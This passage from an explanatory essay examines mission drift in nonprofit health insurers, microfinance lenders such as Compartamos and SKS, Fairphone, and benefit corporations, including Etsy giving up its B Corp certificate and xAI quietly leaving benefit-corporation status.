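When a nonprofit plan is sold, an outside enforcer can fairly reliably preserve its value for the public if the enforcer gets an independent valuation and can refuse a low offer. But the money may not make up for a change in the plan's conduct. CareFirst had revenue of nearly $5 billion and was worth at most about $1.8 billion. At the same ratio, a plan that collects $1 billion a year in premiums would endow a foundation with about $360 million, which could give away about $18 million a year if it spent 5% of its endowment annually. If the plan then raised all its premiums by 13%, its customers would pay $130 million more each year. If only a third of its business were of the kind where Dafny found the increase, they would still pay about $43 million more. These are rough estimates, but they suggest that where a plan dominates its market, a regulator who secures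 a full price and approves the sale may still leave the public worse off.

A regulator can preserve a large nonprofit plan's restraint on prices by refusing to let the plan be sold. Making one plan keep covering sick people at the same price as everyone else is much harder when its rivals select healthy customers. Tax breaks can help, and a state can withdraw them. California did this in 2014, when it ended the state tax exemption of Blue Shield of California, which was still a nonprofit. Withdrawing a tax break penalizes mission drift but doesn't remove the competition that causes it.

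The alternative is to bind every insurer to the same rules. In 1993, after heavy losses at Empire, New York required all insurers selling to individuals and small firms to accept anyone and charge a community rate. Thomasson notes that some studies of such state laws found that healthy people dropped their insurance, while others found almost no change in coverage. Since 2014 federal law has barred insurers in these markets from refusing people or charging them more because they are ill, and has provided subsidies that help keep healthy people insured. Blue Cross plans and their commercial rivals now have to follow a version of community rating, which competition had eroded.

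## Social enterprises: microfinance lenders and Fairphone

Microfinance lenders make small loans, often of a few hundred dollars, to poor people who have no collateral. A lender that subsidizes loans to the poorest with profit from better-off borrowers can lose the better-off borrowers to a rival, as Blue Cross plans lost healthy members. Microfinance also attracted investors, and by 2010 two lenders that had started as charities, one in Mexico and one in India, had sold shares on their countries' stock markets. Studies of hundreds of lenders have found less mission drift, on average, than these two cases suggest.

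### From charities to companies

Muhammad Yunus and Grameen Bank, which he founded in Bangladesh, made microfinance famous and won the 2006 Nobel Peace Prize. Grameen lent to small groups, mostly of women, whose members were responsible for one another's debts. Anyone who defaulted could not borrow again. According to *Microfinance Meets the Market* (Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch, 2009), the best lenders reported repayment rates of 98% or more.

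Nonprofits began much of this lending with donors' money. In the 1980s and 1990s, donors pressed them to cover their costs and then to make a profit. The donors reasoned that small loans are expensive to administer, but that poor people can afford high interest rates, since moneylenders often charge them more than 100% a year. They also thought that subsidies made lenders careless about costs, and that there would never be enough aid to reach everyone without a bank.

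Much of this reasoning is open to doubt. Cull and colleagues point out that a typical informal loan comes from a relative or neighbor and carries no interest, so comparing microfinance lenders with moneylenders makes their rates look too favorable. Morduch and Ogden (2024), in *What Win-Win Lost*, report that high rates do discourage borrowers, and that most lenders made no profit once all the subsidies from donors and social investors were counted.

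Nonprofit lenders that wanted investors had to become companies or set one up. The Bolivian nonprofit PRODEM became the shareholder-owned BancoSol in 1992. Grameen Koota, an Indian lender, started as a nonprofit in 1999 with $35,000 and became a for-profit company in 2007. By late 2010 it claimed 450,000 clients, according to *Microfinance and Social Investment*.

### Compartamos

Compartamos began in Mexico in 1990 as a charity that lent to low-income women, such as shopkeepers and tortilla makers. Its early money came from grants, some of them from CGAP, a consortium of aid donors. The charity later moved its lending into a company, which became a bank in 2006. The company grew from 60,000 customers in 2000 to more than 800,000 in 2007, mostly by reinvesting its profits.

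When Compartamos floated in April 2007, its customers were paying 94% a year for their loans, including a 15% tax on the interest. Nearly a quarter of the interest the bank collected in 2005 was profit, so customers would still have paid very roughly 70% if it had made no profit at all. Most of the rate went on costs and tax, but the profit was still extraordinary by banking standards. Compartamos earned more than 50% on its shareholders' equity in 2004, when Citigroup earned 16%.

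The existing owners of Compartamos sold about 30% of its shares for $450 million. They had paid about $6 million for the whole company between 1998 and 2000, and the flotation valued it at more than $1.5 billion. Lewis (2008) cites CGAP's estimate that their investment had returned about 100% a year for eight years. Compartamos issued no new shares, so it received none of the $450 million (*Oferta Pública Inicial de Banco Compartamos*, 2007).

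Before the sale, the charity owned 39.2% of the bank, the American nonprofit ACCION 18.1%, and the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-sector arm, 10.6%, according to CGAP (2007). Directors and managers held 23.7%, worth about $355 million at the flotation price, and other private Mexican investors held the rest. The non-distribution constraint still applied to the charity's own gains, but not to the company it had set up, so managers could profit from a business that grants had helped to start. The three owners with a public purpose together held about two thirds of the shares, so they could presumably have insisted on lower interest rates.

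Yunus said he was "shocked" and put Compartamos in the same class as the moneylenders Grameen was meant to replace. He thought a microlender should charge at most 10 to 15 percentage points more than it pays for its own funds. Compartamos's defenders replied that its customers would otherwise have had worse options or none. They hoped private investors would raise microfinance funding from about $4 billion a year to $30 billion, enough to serve more than a billion people. The bank's leaders sought high profits because they thought ordinary returns would not attract competitors.

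Cull and colleagues weakened Yunus's case by finding that most nonprofit lenders also charged more than his limit and would have needed larger subsidies to meet it. But Compartamos could have cut its rates substantially and still grown, though more slowly. Its defenders could argue that faster growth justified the higher rates, but not that serving these women required a 50% return.

Compartamos had little competition in Mexico at the time, according to *On Mission Drift in Microfinance Institutions* (Armendáriz and Szafarz, 2011), so competition does not explain its prices. More rivals might have helped its borrowers. *Market Structure and Borrower Welfare in Microfinance* (de Quidt, Fetzer and Ghatak, 2012) simulated several kinds of market using data on real lenders. In the simulations, borrowers could do much worse under a for-profit monopoly, but competing lenders typically served them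 about as well as a benevolent nonprofit would.

### SKS and Andhra Pradesh

SKS, founded by Vikram Akula, also began as a charity. In 2003 the charity set up five trusts to benefit its borrowers. The trusts then represented about 16,600 women. Akula raised donations for the trusts, and they invested the money in a new lending company, according to Microfinance Focus' *SKS Microfinance journey to IPO*. In principle, the borrowers would share in the company's success. DSIJ's *From A Dream To A Nightmare* reported that three prominent trustees left before the flotation after differences with Akula.

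The shares went on sale in August 2010, and investors applied for nearly 14 times as many as were available. After expenses, existing shareholders received 8.8 billion rupees (about $190 million) and the company 6.8 billion, according to Citigroup's *SKS Microfinance IPO*. Unlike the Compartamos sale, this one raised new money to lend. Akula called SKS "a hugely profitable business" and said this was deliberate, because profits would keep investors putting money into the hands of the poor (ICMR's *SKS Microfinance IPO*).

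Much of India's microfinance was in the state of Andhra Pradesh, where lending had grown very rapidly for five years. In 2010, 30 women with microfinance loans killed themselves within 45 days, and 17 of them had reportedly borrowed from SKS, according to NextBillion's *India's SKS Microfinance*. Critics blamed coercive debt collection. It is hard to know how many of the women killed themselves because of debt, since some of a lender's millions of customers will die by suicide in any year, and these reports give no normal rate for comparison. The Center for Global Development's *Backgrounder on India's Microfinance Crisis* (2010) also found the facts unclear.

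On October 15, 2010, the state government issued an emergency law against "usurious interest rates and coercive means". Lenders had to stop work until they registered, and anyone who harassed borrowers faced up to three years in prison. According to the Center for Global Development's *India's Microcredit Monsoon* (2010), N. Srinivasan, a leading observer of Indian microfinance, supported the law's aim but thought the law vague and impractical. Many borrowers in the state then stopped repaying. Knowledge at Wharton's *Big Worries for Small Finance* reported that SKS lost $15.6 million in the first three months of 2011, after a $7.6 million profit in the same months of 2010. In May 2011 India's central bank offered lenders concessions, but the state kept its own law.

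SKS had gone public barely two months before the law, so the flotation itself cannot have caused the earlier years of rapid lending. Private capital had already paid for that growth, and several lenders often competed for the same households. Srinivasan counted 7.31 million microfinance accounts in neighboring Karnataka at the end of 2009, or about 2.6 for every poor household. Yet lenders did not reliably know what a customer owed to other lenders.

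### How a rival can hurt the poorest

McIntosh and Wydick (2005), in *Competition and Microfinance*, model a nonprofit lender that tries to reach as many clients as possible. While it is alone in its market, it uses profits from better-off borrowers to subsidize loans to the poorest. A second lender then offers the profitable borrowers a better rate. Whether the original lender matches the offer or loses those borrowers, it has less profit to fund the subsidy, so the poorest have to pay more or go without loans. The better-off borrowers gain from the lower rates.

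Another charity competing for the same clients would have the same effect as a commercial bank. Competition also changes how donors should give. McIntosh and Wydick found that reserving grants for poor borrowers makes no difference to the results of a lender with no rivals. The restriction becomes critical once the lender has rivals, presumably because it might otherwise use the grant to keep its profitable clients.

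The model also includes harm from hidden debts. As the number of lenders grows, each knows less about what its customers owe the others. The most impatient borrowers take several loans at once, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose that lending $100 for a year costs a lender $20, including the cost of its funds, and that defaulters repay nothing. If 2% of borrowers default, the lender has to charge about 22% interest to break even. If multiple borrowing raises defaults to 8%, it has to charge about 30%. Because the lender cannot tell who has borrowed elsewhere, it also charges the higher rate to careful customers with a single loan.

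*Microfinance mission drift?* (Mersland and Strøm, 2010) objects that the model assumes a fixed number of customers. The lenders studied were increasing their client numbers by 44% a year, so a lender that lost profitable borrowers could often find others. That helps only if new lenders enter areas that have few lenders. *How Rising Competition Among Microfinance Institutions Affects Incumbent Lenders* (McIntosh, de Janvry and Sadoulet, 2004) reports that in Uganda, lenders of every kind tended to enter districts where microfinance was already common.

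Competition might even help the poorest. *Borrower Targeting Under Microfinance Competition with Motivated Microfinance Institutions and Strategic Complementarity* (Guha and Chowdhury, 2014) models a lender with a social mission that, without rivals, may prefer borrowers who are not so poor. Competition can then encourage lending to the poor, depending on inequality, lending technology and whether people can borrow from several lenders at once. Theory alone cannot settle which effect is larger.

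### New rivals in Uganda

McIntosh and colleagues followed FINCA Uganda, the country's largest microfinance lender, as competitors moved into its territory between 1998 and 2002. FINCA lent through "village banks", groups of at least 20 people who guaranteed one another's loans and had to save. Members of 780 groups reported which of eleven other lenders worked nearby and when each had arrived. The researchers then compared each group before and after a rival arrived, so lasting differences between places could not distort the result.

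When rivals arrived, FINCA's clients did not leave in larger numbers, new ones joined at the same rate, and the average loan stayed about the same size. But repayment got worse. On average, 10.6% of a group's clients had an excellent repayment record. That share fell by about one percentage point when a lender to small groups arrived and by about two for each additional lender to individuals. The share with a very poor record did not change significantly. Savings fell by about $24 per client when a lender to individuals arrived, compared with an average balance of $54.

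This pattern suggests that clients stayed with FINCA but also borrowed elsewhere. Other lenders required savings too, so a client with two loans had to divide her savings between them. The researchers inferred the extra loans because they had no access to the other lenders' records. More village banks nearby slightly improved FINCA's repayment, which suggests that the type of rival matters as well as the number. The researchers recommended a credit bureau, where lenders could look up a customer's total debts.

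In a separate analysis of 6,517 clients, those with large businesses were much more likely to leave FINCA when a small-group lender arrived. Their loans may well have subsidized loans to other clients, as in McIntosh and Wydick's model. But the study did not measure what happened to the poorest clients, so it supports the model's account of hidden debts better than its account of lost profits.

The change was faster in Bolivia, where banks attracted by high profits in microlending began to pursue the microlenders' customers. The share of borrowers moving from microlenders to commercial lenders rose from 2.5% to more than 25% within a year, according to *Banking on Competition*. Debts and defaults rose among the microlenders' remaining borrowers.

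### Why loan size misleads

Few lenders know their customers' incomes, so researchers usually measure drift by average loan size. Poorer people tend to borrow less, so a rising average may mean that a lender is shifting away from them. Researchers also look at the shares of women and rural borrowers, and at whether a lender has moved from group loans to individual ones.

Loan size is a reasonable guide when comparing many lenders at one time. In a large dataset that Cull and colleagues cite, a lender whose share of loans under $300 was ten percentage points higher reported a share of poor customers about nine points higher. It is a poorer guide to change at a single lender. Armendáriz and Szafarz point out that lenders commonly offer larger loans to clients who have repaid earlier ones, and that some take on better-off clients in order to subsidize poor ones. Suppose a lender has 100 poor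 clients who borrow $100 each. It could double its average loan in any of these ways:

| What the lender does | Poor clients | Average loan |
|---|---|---|
| Lends $200 each to the same clients after they repay | 100 | $200 |
| Keeps all 100 and adds 50 better-off clients who borrow $400 each | 100 | $200 |
| Replaces 50 of them with better-off clients who borrow $300 each | 50 | $200 |

Only the lender that replaced half its poor clients has drifted, but average loan size does not show which lender that is. The average can also fail to reveal drift. If a lender loses its largest borrowers to a rival, its average loan falls and it appears more committed to the poor, even if it has gained no poor clients.

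Loan sizes are also hard to compare between countries, because $300 buys more in Bangladesh than in Mexico. Among the ten largest microfinance lenders, the average loan in 2007 was about $175 at the four whose stated mission was to reduce poverty and $1,065 at the other six. The gap was far smaller as a share of income per head. In 2006, the average loan was 25% of income per head at the four and 35% at the other six.

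None of the usual measures of mission drift includes price. Compartamos would look faithful to its mission on most of them because it lent small sums to low-income women. The interest rate alone would also be a poor measure, since a lender that makes tiny loans in remote villages has high costs to cover. How much of the rate becomes profit, and what the lender does with that profit, are more informative.

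### Profitable nonprofits and commercial banks

Cull and colleagues used data from 2002 to 2004 to compare 346 lenders that together had nearly 18 million borrowers. The table shows the median for each type of lender. Loan size is a percentage of the income of a household at the country's 20th income percentile, and interest is adjusted for inflation.

| | Nonprofit lenders | Profitable nonprofits | Microfinance banks |
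|---|---|---|---|
| Average loan | 48% | 60% | 224% |
| Women among borrowers | 85% | 86% | 52% |
| Running costs per $100 lent | $26 | $21 | $12 |
| Interest rate | 25% | 26% | 13% |
| Return on equity | 3.4% | 11.4% | 10.0% |
| Subsidy per borrower | $233 | $199 | $0 |

The banks, most of which were for-profit, charged about half as much as the nonprofits because they made larger loans, which take little more work than small ones. They also served different customers. Even profitable nonprofits, whose return on equity was slightly higher than the banks', served customers much more like those of other nonprofits than those of banks. Needing to make money was therefore not enough to lead a lender to serve the same customers as a bank. The right to pay profits out to investors may matter more, although many of the banks may have chosen better-off customers from the start.

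These lenders had volunteered their data, and the sample leaned toward those that took profitability seriously. When the researchers assumed a more realistic cost of borrowing, the median nonprofit no longer made a profit.

Nonprofits served about half of all the borrowers in the sample and nearly three quarters of the women, while banks served a quarter of the borrowers and 6% of the women. These figures do not support the claim that commercial lenders reach more people. In Bangladesh, Grameen and the nonprofits BRAC and ASA together served nearly 20 million people, far more than Compartamos or SKS, without selling shares to the public. But Bangladesh is densely populated and labor is cheap there, so lenders elsewhere may be unable to grow as large without investors.

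Even expensive commercial credit can help borrowers. Karlan and Zinman (2006), whom Cull and colleagues cite, persuaded a high-interest South African lender to approve a random selection of applicants it had narrowly rejected. Two years later, those who got loans were more likely to have work and less likely to go hungry than those who did not. The lender made consumer loans and was not a typical microlender, but the result is evidence against critics who treat high rates as proof of harm.

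### Little average drift

Mersland and Strøm looked for drift at 379 lenders in 74 countries, using rating agencies' data for 1998 to 2008. The average loan was slightly smaller in 2007 than in 1999, although income per head in developing countries nearly doubled between 1998 and 2008. Group lending and rural lending became more common. The only sign of drift was that fewer lenders gave priority to women.

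They also found that a lender's average loan grew when its profit per client or its cost per client rose, and that cost had the larger effect. A lender under pressure to earn more could therefore avoid making larger loans by lowering its cost per client.

An industry-wide average can hide drift at individual lenders, especially if new lenders with small loans joined the sample in later years. Mersland and Strøm did not separately follow nonprofits that became companies, and said that such a study was still needed. *Mission Drift in Microfinance* (2009), which covers 600 lenders in 84 countries, did find larger loans and wealthier clients at lenders that were commercializing fast. But its data come from a single year, so it cannot show how any lender changed over time.

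de Quidt, Fetzer and Ghatak (2016), in *Commercialization and the Decline of Joint Liability Microcredit*, found a decline in group lending, contrary to Mersland and Strøm's earlier figures. They argue that both competition and the shift to for-profit lending encourage lenders to drop group contracts. That is a change in method, and it becomes drift only if the people who relied on groups lose their access to loans.

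Studies that measure competition directly do not show that it drives lenders toward richer customers. Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch (2013), in *Banks and Microbanks*, found that microlenders made smaller loans and reached more women in countries where ordinary banks had spread further. *Does competition enhance the double-bottom-line performance of microfinance institutions?* followed 1,139 lenders in 59 countries from 2005 to 2014. It found that under competition, lenders had weaker finances and reached fewer people, but their clients were poorer. Assefa, Hermes and Meesters (2010), in *Competition and Performance of Microfinance Institutions*, also linked intense competition to worse overall performance.

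Lenders may be looking for poorer customers because banks have taken the others. Or they may be losing their better-off clients, as FINCA did in Uganda, which would make the remaining clients poorer on average without any new lending to the poor. The drop in the number of people reached fits the second explanation better. If that explanation is right, competition has left these lenders smaller and financially weaker, which hurts the poor but is not mission drift.

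### Fairphone

Fairphone, an Amsterdam company, grew out of a campaign about the minerals in electronics and now sells smartphones made with more care for miners, factory workers and the environment. Joep Cornelissen, Mirjam Werner and two colleagues studied the company from its beginnings to early 2015, according to RSM, the Rotterdam business school where Cornelissen and Werner worked. They found that the company was at acute risk of mission drift in its first years, when it was under pressure to commercialize and show growth.

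Fairphone stopped treating its campaign and its business as competing aims. Its people came to describe it as a "campaigning enterprise", in which selling a phone was a way to show that the industry could work differently. Werner thinks social enterprises should settle such a dual identity early, and that many go out of business because they concentrate on selling and compromise their social mission.

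The leaders of Compartamos and SKS had also decided early how profit and purpose fitted together. They believed that high profits would attract the capital to serve more poor people, and they acted on that belief. A clear dual purpose can therefore support very commercial conduct, depending on what the founders think profit is for. Customers also affect how closely a company keeps to its mission. Fairphone buyers are often paying for the mission, so the company would risk losing sales by abandoning it, whereas microfinance borrowers mainly want a loan they can afford.

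In *Education or experience?*, Zhang, Li and Meng (2024) looked for more general evidence on founders in an international survey of entrepreneurs. Social enterprises with better-educated founders drifted less from their missions, and those with founders of intermediate age drifted most. These are correlations, and educated founders may also find it easier to raise money from patient investors.

The Fairphone study ends little more than a year after the company began selling phones, too soon to know whether its early clarity would last. Fairphone stayed in business and released its sixth-generation phone in June 2025. A better test of its mission than survival would be how the share of responsibly mined metal in each phone, the pay of assembly workers and the number of years owners keep their phones have changed as the company has grown.

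## Benefit corporations

Fairphone's founders chose their company's purpose themselves. Since 2010, American states have let founders write such a purpose into a company's legal form, as a benefit corporation. Maryland was the first, and by the end of 2023, 42 states and the District of Columbia had such a law (Dammann 2024, *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*). A benefit corporation has neither a non-distribution constraint nor an asset lock, so its shareholders can still take out the profits and sell the business. Its main protection for the mission is a legal duty on its directors.

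### What Delaware law requires

Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, adopted its version, the public benefit corporation (PBC), in 2013. A PBC's charter must state that the company is a PBC and name at least one specific public benefit. Almost any good cause qualifies, because the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* defines a benefit as a positive effect, or a reduction in negative effects, on people, communities or interests other than shareholders in their role as shareholders. The effect may be artistic, religious, medical or technological, among other kinds.

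The directors of a benefit corporation must balance its public benefit against the shareholders' financial interests and the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, but the law does not say how much weight to give each. A decision satisfies this duty if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest, and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Few decisions would fail that test. Unless the charter says otherwise, directors who get the balance wrong without a conflict of interest have not acted in bad faith, so they will rarely have to pay damages.

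At least every two years, the company must send its shareholders a statement on how well it has promoted the benefit and the interests of those it affects. The statement covers the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company met the objectives. The board chooses the objectives and the standards. The company does not have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it.

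Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. The people the benefit is meant to help cannot sue. In Dammann's example, a PBC's charter promises to support a particular city's economy, but the city can do nothing in court if the company ignores the promise.

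A PBC can become an ordinary company by amending its charter, which requires board approval and a shareholder vote. Just before 2020, a company needed the votes of two thirds of its outstanding shares to enter or leave the form, according to *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy* (Chen and Mezzanotti, 2026). A 2020 amendment reduced this to a simple majority, so founders who keep 35% of the votes can no longer block an exit on their own. The change made it easier for existing companies to become PBCs, but Fisch and Davidoff Solomon ask what value the statute provides when shareholders can abandon the form so freely.

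### The B Corp certificate

People often confuse benefit corporations, a legal form, with B Corps, which are companies certified by B Lab. B Lab is a private nonprofit that also lobbied for the benefit corporation laws. A company can have the legal form, the certification, both or neither.

| | Delaware PBC | Certified B Corp |
|---|---|---|
| Source | State law and the company's charter | B Lab |
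| Entry requirement | A stated public benefit | A minimum standard of social and environmental performance |
| Outside check | None, unless the charter requires one | B Lab verifies the company's answers |
| Effect on directors | They must balance three interests | None from the certificate itself |
| How it ends | The board and a majority of shares approve a charter amendment | The company gives it up or no longer qualifies |

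B Lab certifies companies based on what they have done, while the benefit corporation legal form governs how directors may make decisions in the future. B Lab requires certified companies in Delaware to adopt the legal form as well. Staples and Sharma (2026) point out in *Social Mission and Startup Survival* that a study of certified companies is a poor guide to benefit corporations in general, because certification costs money and tends to attract stronger and more established firms.

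### A takeover bid

Suppose a listed public benefit corporation makes cheap water filters, and its charter names safe drinking water for poor households as its public benefit. Its 100 million shares trade at $20. A larger company offers $30 a share and plans to stop making the cheap filters. The board turns the offer down.

The law permits the directors to refuse the offer for the sake of the households, and to say so openly, provided they studied the offer and had no personal stake in refusing it. But the law does not require them to refuse. They would also have met their duty if they had weighed the filters against an extra $1 billion for shareholders and chosen the money.

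If the board accepted the offer, neither the households nor a charity that hands out the filters could sue. A shareholder with 100,000 shares could, because they are worth $2 million at the market price, even though they are only 0.1% of the company. But that shareholder would be suing to stop a sale that pays them an extra $1 million. They would have to convince a judge that no sensible person would have sold, and they would have no financial loss to claim for.

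Shareholders who wanted the sale could use the same right to sue a board that refused it, arguing that the board had given too little weight to their financial interests. The court would apply the same test, which is lenient to the board. Electing new directors would probably work better, since a new board could accept the bid or propose giving up PBC status.

An ordinary company's board may have less freedom than a PBC's to refuse a high offer. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gave the example of Elon Musk's 2022 bid for Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to run a public forum, Gadinis said, the price was so far above their advisers' valuation that refusing would have breached their duties. Many lawyers think ordinary boards have more room than this. Dammann notes that a board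 can usually protect other groups by saying that this serves shareholders in the long run, though that argument is harder to make against a very high cash offer. The PBC form therefore helps most when a board wants to refuse a great deal of money and needs to give its real reason.

### Who invests in PBCs

Finance theory predicts that investors will avoid a company whose directors may put other people's interests ahead of the investors' own. Chen and Mezzanotti tested this with records of all the Delaware public benefit corporations (PBCs) registered up to the end of 2024, more than 6,000 in total. Among companies founded between 2013 and 2021, 11.2% of PBCs raised venture capital within three years, compared with 5.6% of other start-ups.

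The raw comparison exaggerates the difference. Among start-ups founded in the same year, excluding companies that became PBCs after they were founded, the PBCs' advantage was 2.9 percentage points. That gap is still large, and it stayed about the same after controlling for industry and location.

Investors seem to have accepted the form willingly. The researchers found 372 companies that had both converted to PBC status and raised venture capital. Nearly 80% of them converted in or after the quarter of their first venture investment, when the investors could usually have vetoed the change.

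Investors' aims seem to explain much of this. A venture firm was 13 percentage points more likely to back a PBC in a given year after it had raised a fund with social goals. Some states have barred public pension funds, which are large investors in venture funds, from considering anything but financial returns. After a state passed such a law, the share of venture deals there that involved PBCs fell by 0.9 percentage points, compared with an average of 1.2%. The number of new PBCs also fell, from about 700 in 2020 to about 400 in 2023, as enthusiasm for socially minded investing faded.

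Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon, in *The Future or Fancy?*, also find growing acceptance among venture investors, but argue that PBC status may be a secondary factor in their decisions. An investor who expects the form to change little has no reason to object to it. The funding figures therefore show that PBC status does not deter investors, but not that PBCs behave differently from other companies. If investors with social goals later sell to investors without them, the new owners can vote to give up PBC status.

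A costly mission might also make a company more likely to fail. Staples and Sharma followed 99 benefit corporations and 138 ordinary companies that started in California in 2012 and 2013. By 2025, 18.2% of the benefit corporations and 24.6% of the ordinary companies were still active. With so few companies, the difference could easily be due to chance. The true gap could range from about 17 percentage points in the ordinary companies' favor to four points in the benefit corporations' favor, so the study does not rule out a serious disadvantage for benefit corporations.

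### The missing reports

Most states require more of a benefit corporation's report than Delaware does. They follow a model law that requires the company to publish a report on its website every year. The report must describe what the company did for the public and what hindered it, and assess its overall performance against a third-party standard, but it does not have to be audited.

In July 2014, Murray looked for the benefit reports of 100 active benefit corporations in California, Hawaii, New York and Virginia (*An Early Report on Benefit Reports*, 2015). He had expected 30% to 60% to comply, but only 8% had a report. Some of the companies were probably barely operating, since 24 had no website and 22 of those did not answer his messages. Without those 22, the rate was still about 10%. One company said it had not reported because it had no revenue yet, but the law does not accept that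 as an excuse.

Compliance may have improved since, but *Benefit Corporations* (Wilburn and Wilburn, 2019), a later and much larger study, checked 1,530 companies and found that most had published no report. The excellent reports came from companies that already held the B Corp certificate or had worked on social responsibility before adopting the form. This suggests that committed companies write good reports and that the legal duty to report has little effect on the rest. According to NH Business Review's *B Corp's paperwork puzzle*, many benefit corporations in New Hampshire had released no report well over a year after incorporating, even though the state sends reminders.

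Outsiders cannot make the same count in Delaware, because a public benefit corporation (PBC) there can send its statement to shareholders alone. Customers and employees may therefore have no official document that helps them judge whether a Delaware PBC has drifted. B Lab opposed this part of the Delaware law as too flexible, and its *Benefit Corporations* recommends that companies publish their reports anyway.

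### Etsy gives up its certificate

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, became a certified B Corp in 2012 and went public in April 2015 at $16 a share. Its costs then rose while its sales growth slowed. In March 2017, when the shares were 37% below the offer price, the hedge fund Black-and-White Capital wrote to the board to criticize its management and suggest a possible sale, according to Market Realist's *Etsy in 2017* (2018). In May the fund, which owned about 2% of Etsy, made the demand public. It thought Etsy would fetch $15.50 a share if sold immediately and could be worth $30 if it were better run (Fortune, *Etsy Might Sell Itself If a Hedge Fund Has Its Way*, 2017).

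B Lab had given Etsy, an ordinary Delaware corporation, until December 2017 to become a public benefit corporation or lose its B Corp certification. In November, Josh Silverman, the new chief executive, announced that Etsy would give up the certification. He called conversion "a complicated, and untested process for existing public companies", in a statement that EcommerceBytes' *Etsy Gives Up B Corp Status to Maintain Corporate Structure* reprinted in full.

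Silverman had a point, because in 2017 conversion needed the votes of two thirds of all outstanding shares, and a fund that wanted a quick sale was unlikely to vote for it. The first PBC to list on a stock exchange, the education company Laureate, had listed only that February. Veeva Systems, a software company that was already public, converted in 2021, after the requirement had fallen to a simple majority.

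Investor pressure probably made conversion less attractive to Etsy, but it may not have been the deciding factor. Silverman said Etsy had been publicly ruling out conversion "over the past year", so the company may have taken that position before the hedge fund's letter. Fortune's *Etsy Gets More Businesslike but Not Without Losses* (2017) described the certificate as one sacrifice in a wider effort to make the company more businesslike.

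Giving up the certificate did not change the directors' legal duties. Etsy lost an outside check on its conduct and replaced it with its own goals. Silverman promised to build these into employees' performance targets, including his own, and to report on them publicly. Whether Etsy drifted depends on how it then treated its sellers and staff, which the certificate does not show. If Etsy had become a PBC, Black-and-White could still have demanded a sale, and its 2% stake would have been large enough for it to sue the board.

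### xAI leaves without announcing it

Musk founded the AI company xAI in March 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada. Its stated purpose was to have a "material positive impact" on society and the environment, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. Nevada required it to have its impact assessed every year and to publish a report.

By May 9, 2024, xAI had ended its status as a benefit corporation. It did not announce the change, which became public in 2025 after the watchdog group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology found the filings and CNBC reported on them. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* cites the state's records. According to a news video on Dailymotion, xAI never published an impact report.

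For a year after xAI stopped being a public benefit corporation (PBC), people with good reason to know did not notice. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), a law review article published that spring, used xAI as one of three examples of AI companies that had built public aims into their governance. In May 2025, a news agency report in Fortune (2025) listed xAI as a PBC. That month Sam Altman, who runs its rival OpenAI, named xAI among the AI developers that used the form. Musk's lawyer also called xAI a PBC in a court filing that month, in a lawsuit that accused OpenAI of abandoning its mission.

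xAI gave no public reason for leaving. It raised $6 billion later in May 2024, so investors may have asked for the change. But venture investors do not generally avoid PBCs, and Anthropic, one of xAI's main competitors, has raised far more money as one. Competition for capital therefore did not force xAI out of the form. The company may simply have wanted to avoid the yearly report, or Musk may have seen no use for a duty that limited nobody but himself and his directors. The timing alone cannot settle it.

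xAI bought the social network X in March 2025 and did not take back its benefit status, according to TipRanks' *Elon Musk's xAI Secretly Changed Its Public Benefit Corporation Status*. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, has since acquired xAI and owns all of it, as the Wikipedia article *xAI (company)* records. Restoring the status would now achieve very little. Under a rule like Delaware's, the only shareholder able to sue xAI for neglecting the public would be SpaceX.

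xAI's exit is clear evidence of a change in legal commitment, but weak evidence of mission drift. A company that never published a report left no record of what it did for the public while it was a benefit corporation, so nobody can measure how far its conduct moved afterward.

### Willing directors and everyone else

Defenders of the public benefit corporation (PBC) compare it with the ordinary company, where directors who give up profit for a social purpose risk a lawsuit, or at least have to pretend that profit was the reason. Chen and Mezzanotti argue that PBC status removes this obstacle and so offers a stronger, though incomplete, commitment than ordinary incorporation. Shareholders also have fair warning, since they can learn from a PBC's charter before they buy that the board may put the mission ahead of the price.

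All of this helps directors who already want to keep to the mission, but others can treat the public benefit as one of three considerations and give it very little weight. Founders can use the charter to close some of these gaps. To see whether they had, Dammann read the charters of all 19 PBCs that had been publicly traded by the end of 2023, excluding shell companies formed to make acquisitions, and compared most of them with the charters of similar ordinary companies.

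| Possible protection | Listed PBCs that had it |
|---|---|
| More than a simple majority needed to end PBC status | 4 of 19 |
| Shares with extra votes, usually held by founders | 9 of 19 |
| B Corp certificate, held directly or through subsidiaries | 12 of 19 |
| Easier lawsuits for shareholders who want to enforce the benefit | 0 of 19 |

Of the 15 companies that let a simple majority end their PBC status, 13 required a larger majority to change other parts of their charter. Their lawyers therefore knew how to make the public benefit clause harder to remove, but did not do so.

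Dammann is more hopeful than these figures might suggest. Sixteen of the 19 companies had at least one of the first three protections, and those whose law firms had more experience with listed PBCs tended to have stronger charters. He thinks legislators should wait while companies experiment. But counting all three protections equally overstates their strength. Founders' extra votes protect the mission only while the founders believe in it, and many ordinary companies give founders extra votes for other reasons. The certificate describes past conduct, and a company can give it up, as Etsy did.

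Veeva, the insurer Lemonade and the eyewear company Warby Parker were all still listed PBCs in November 2026, according to Ortutay, so the form can survive on the stock market. This does not show that the companies kept to their missions. Dammann found that listed PBCs were essentially indistinguishable from ordinary companies in board makeup and in ratings for social and environmental conduct. Such ratings are crude, but some difference should have appeared if the form had changed these companies much.

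Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. The law will allow directors to bear that cost, but shareholders will still be able to replace them. Some founders have tried to solve this by giving a separate board power over the investors.

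## Mission boards inside larger companies: Ben & Jerry's and DeepMind

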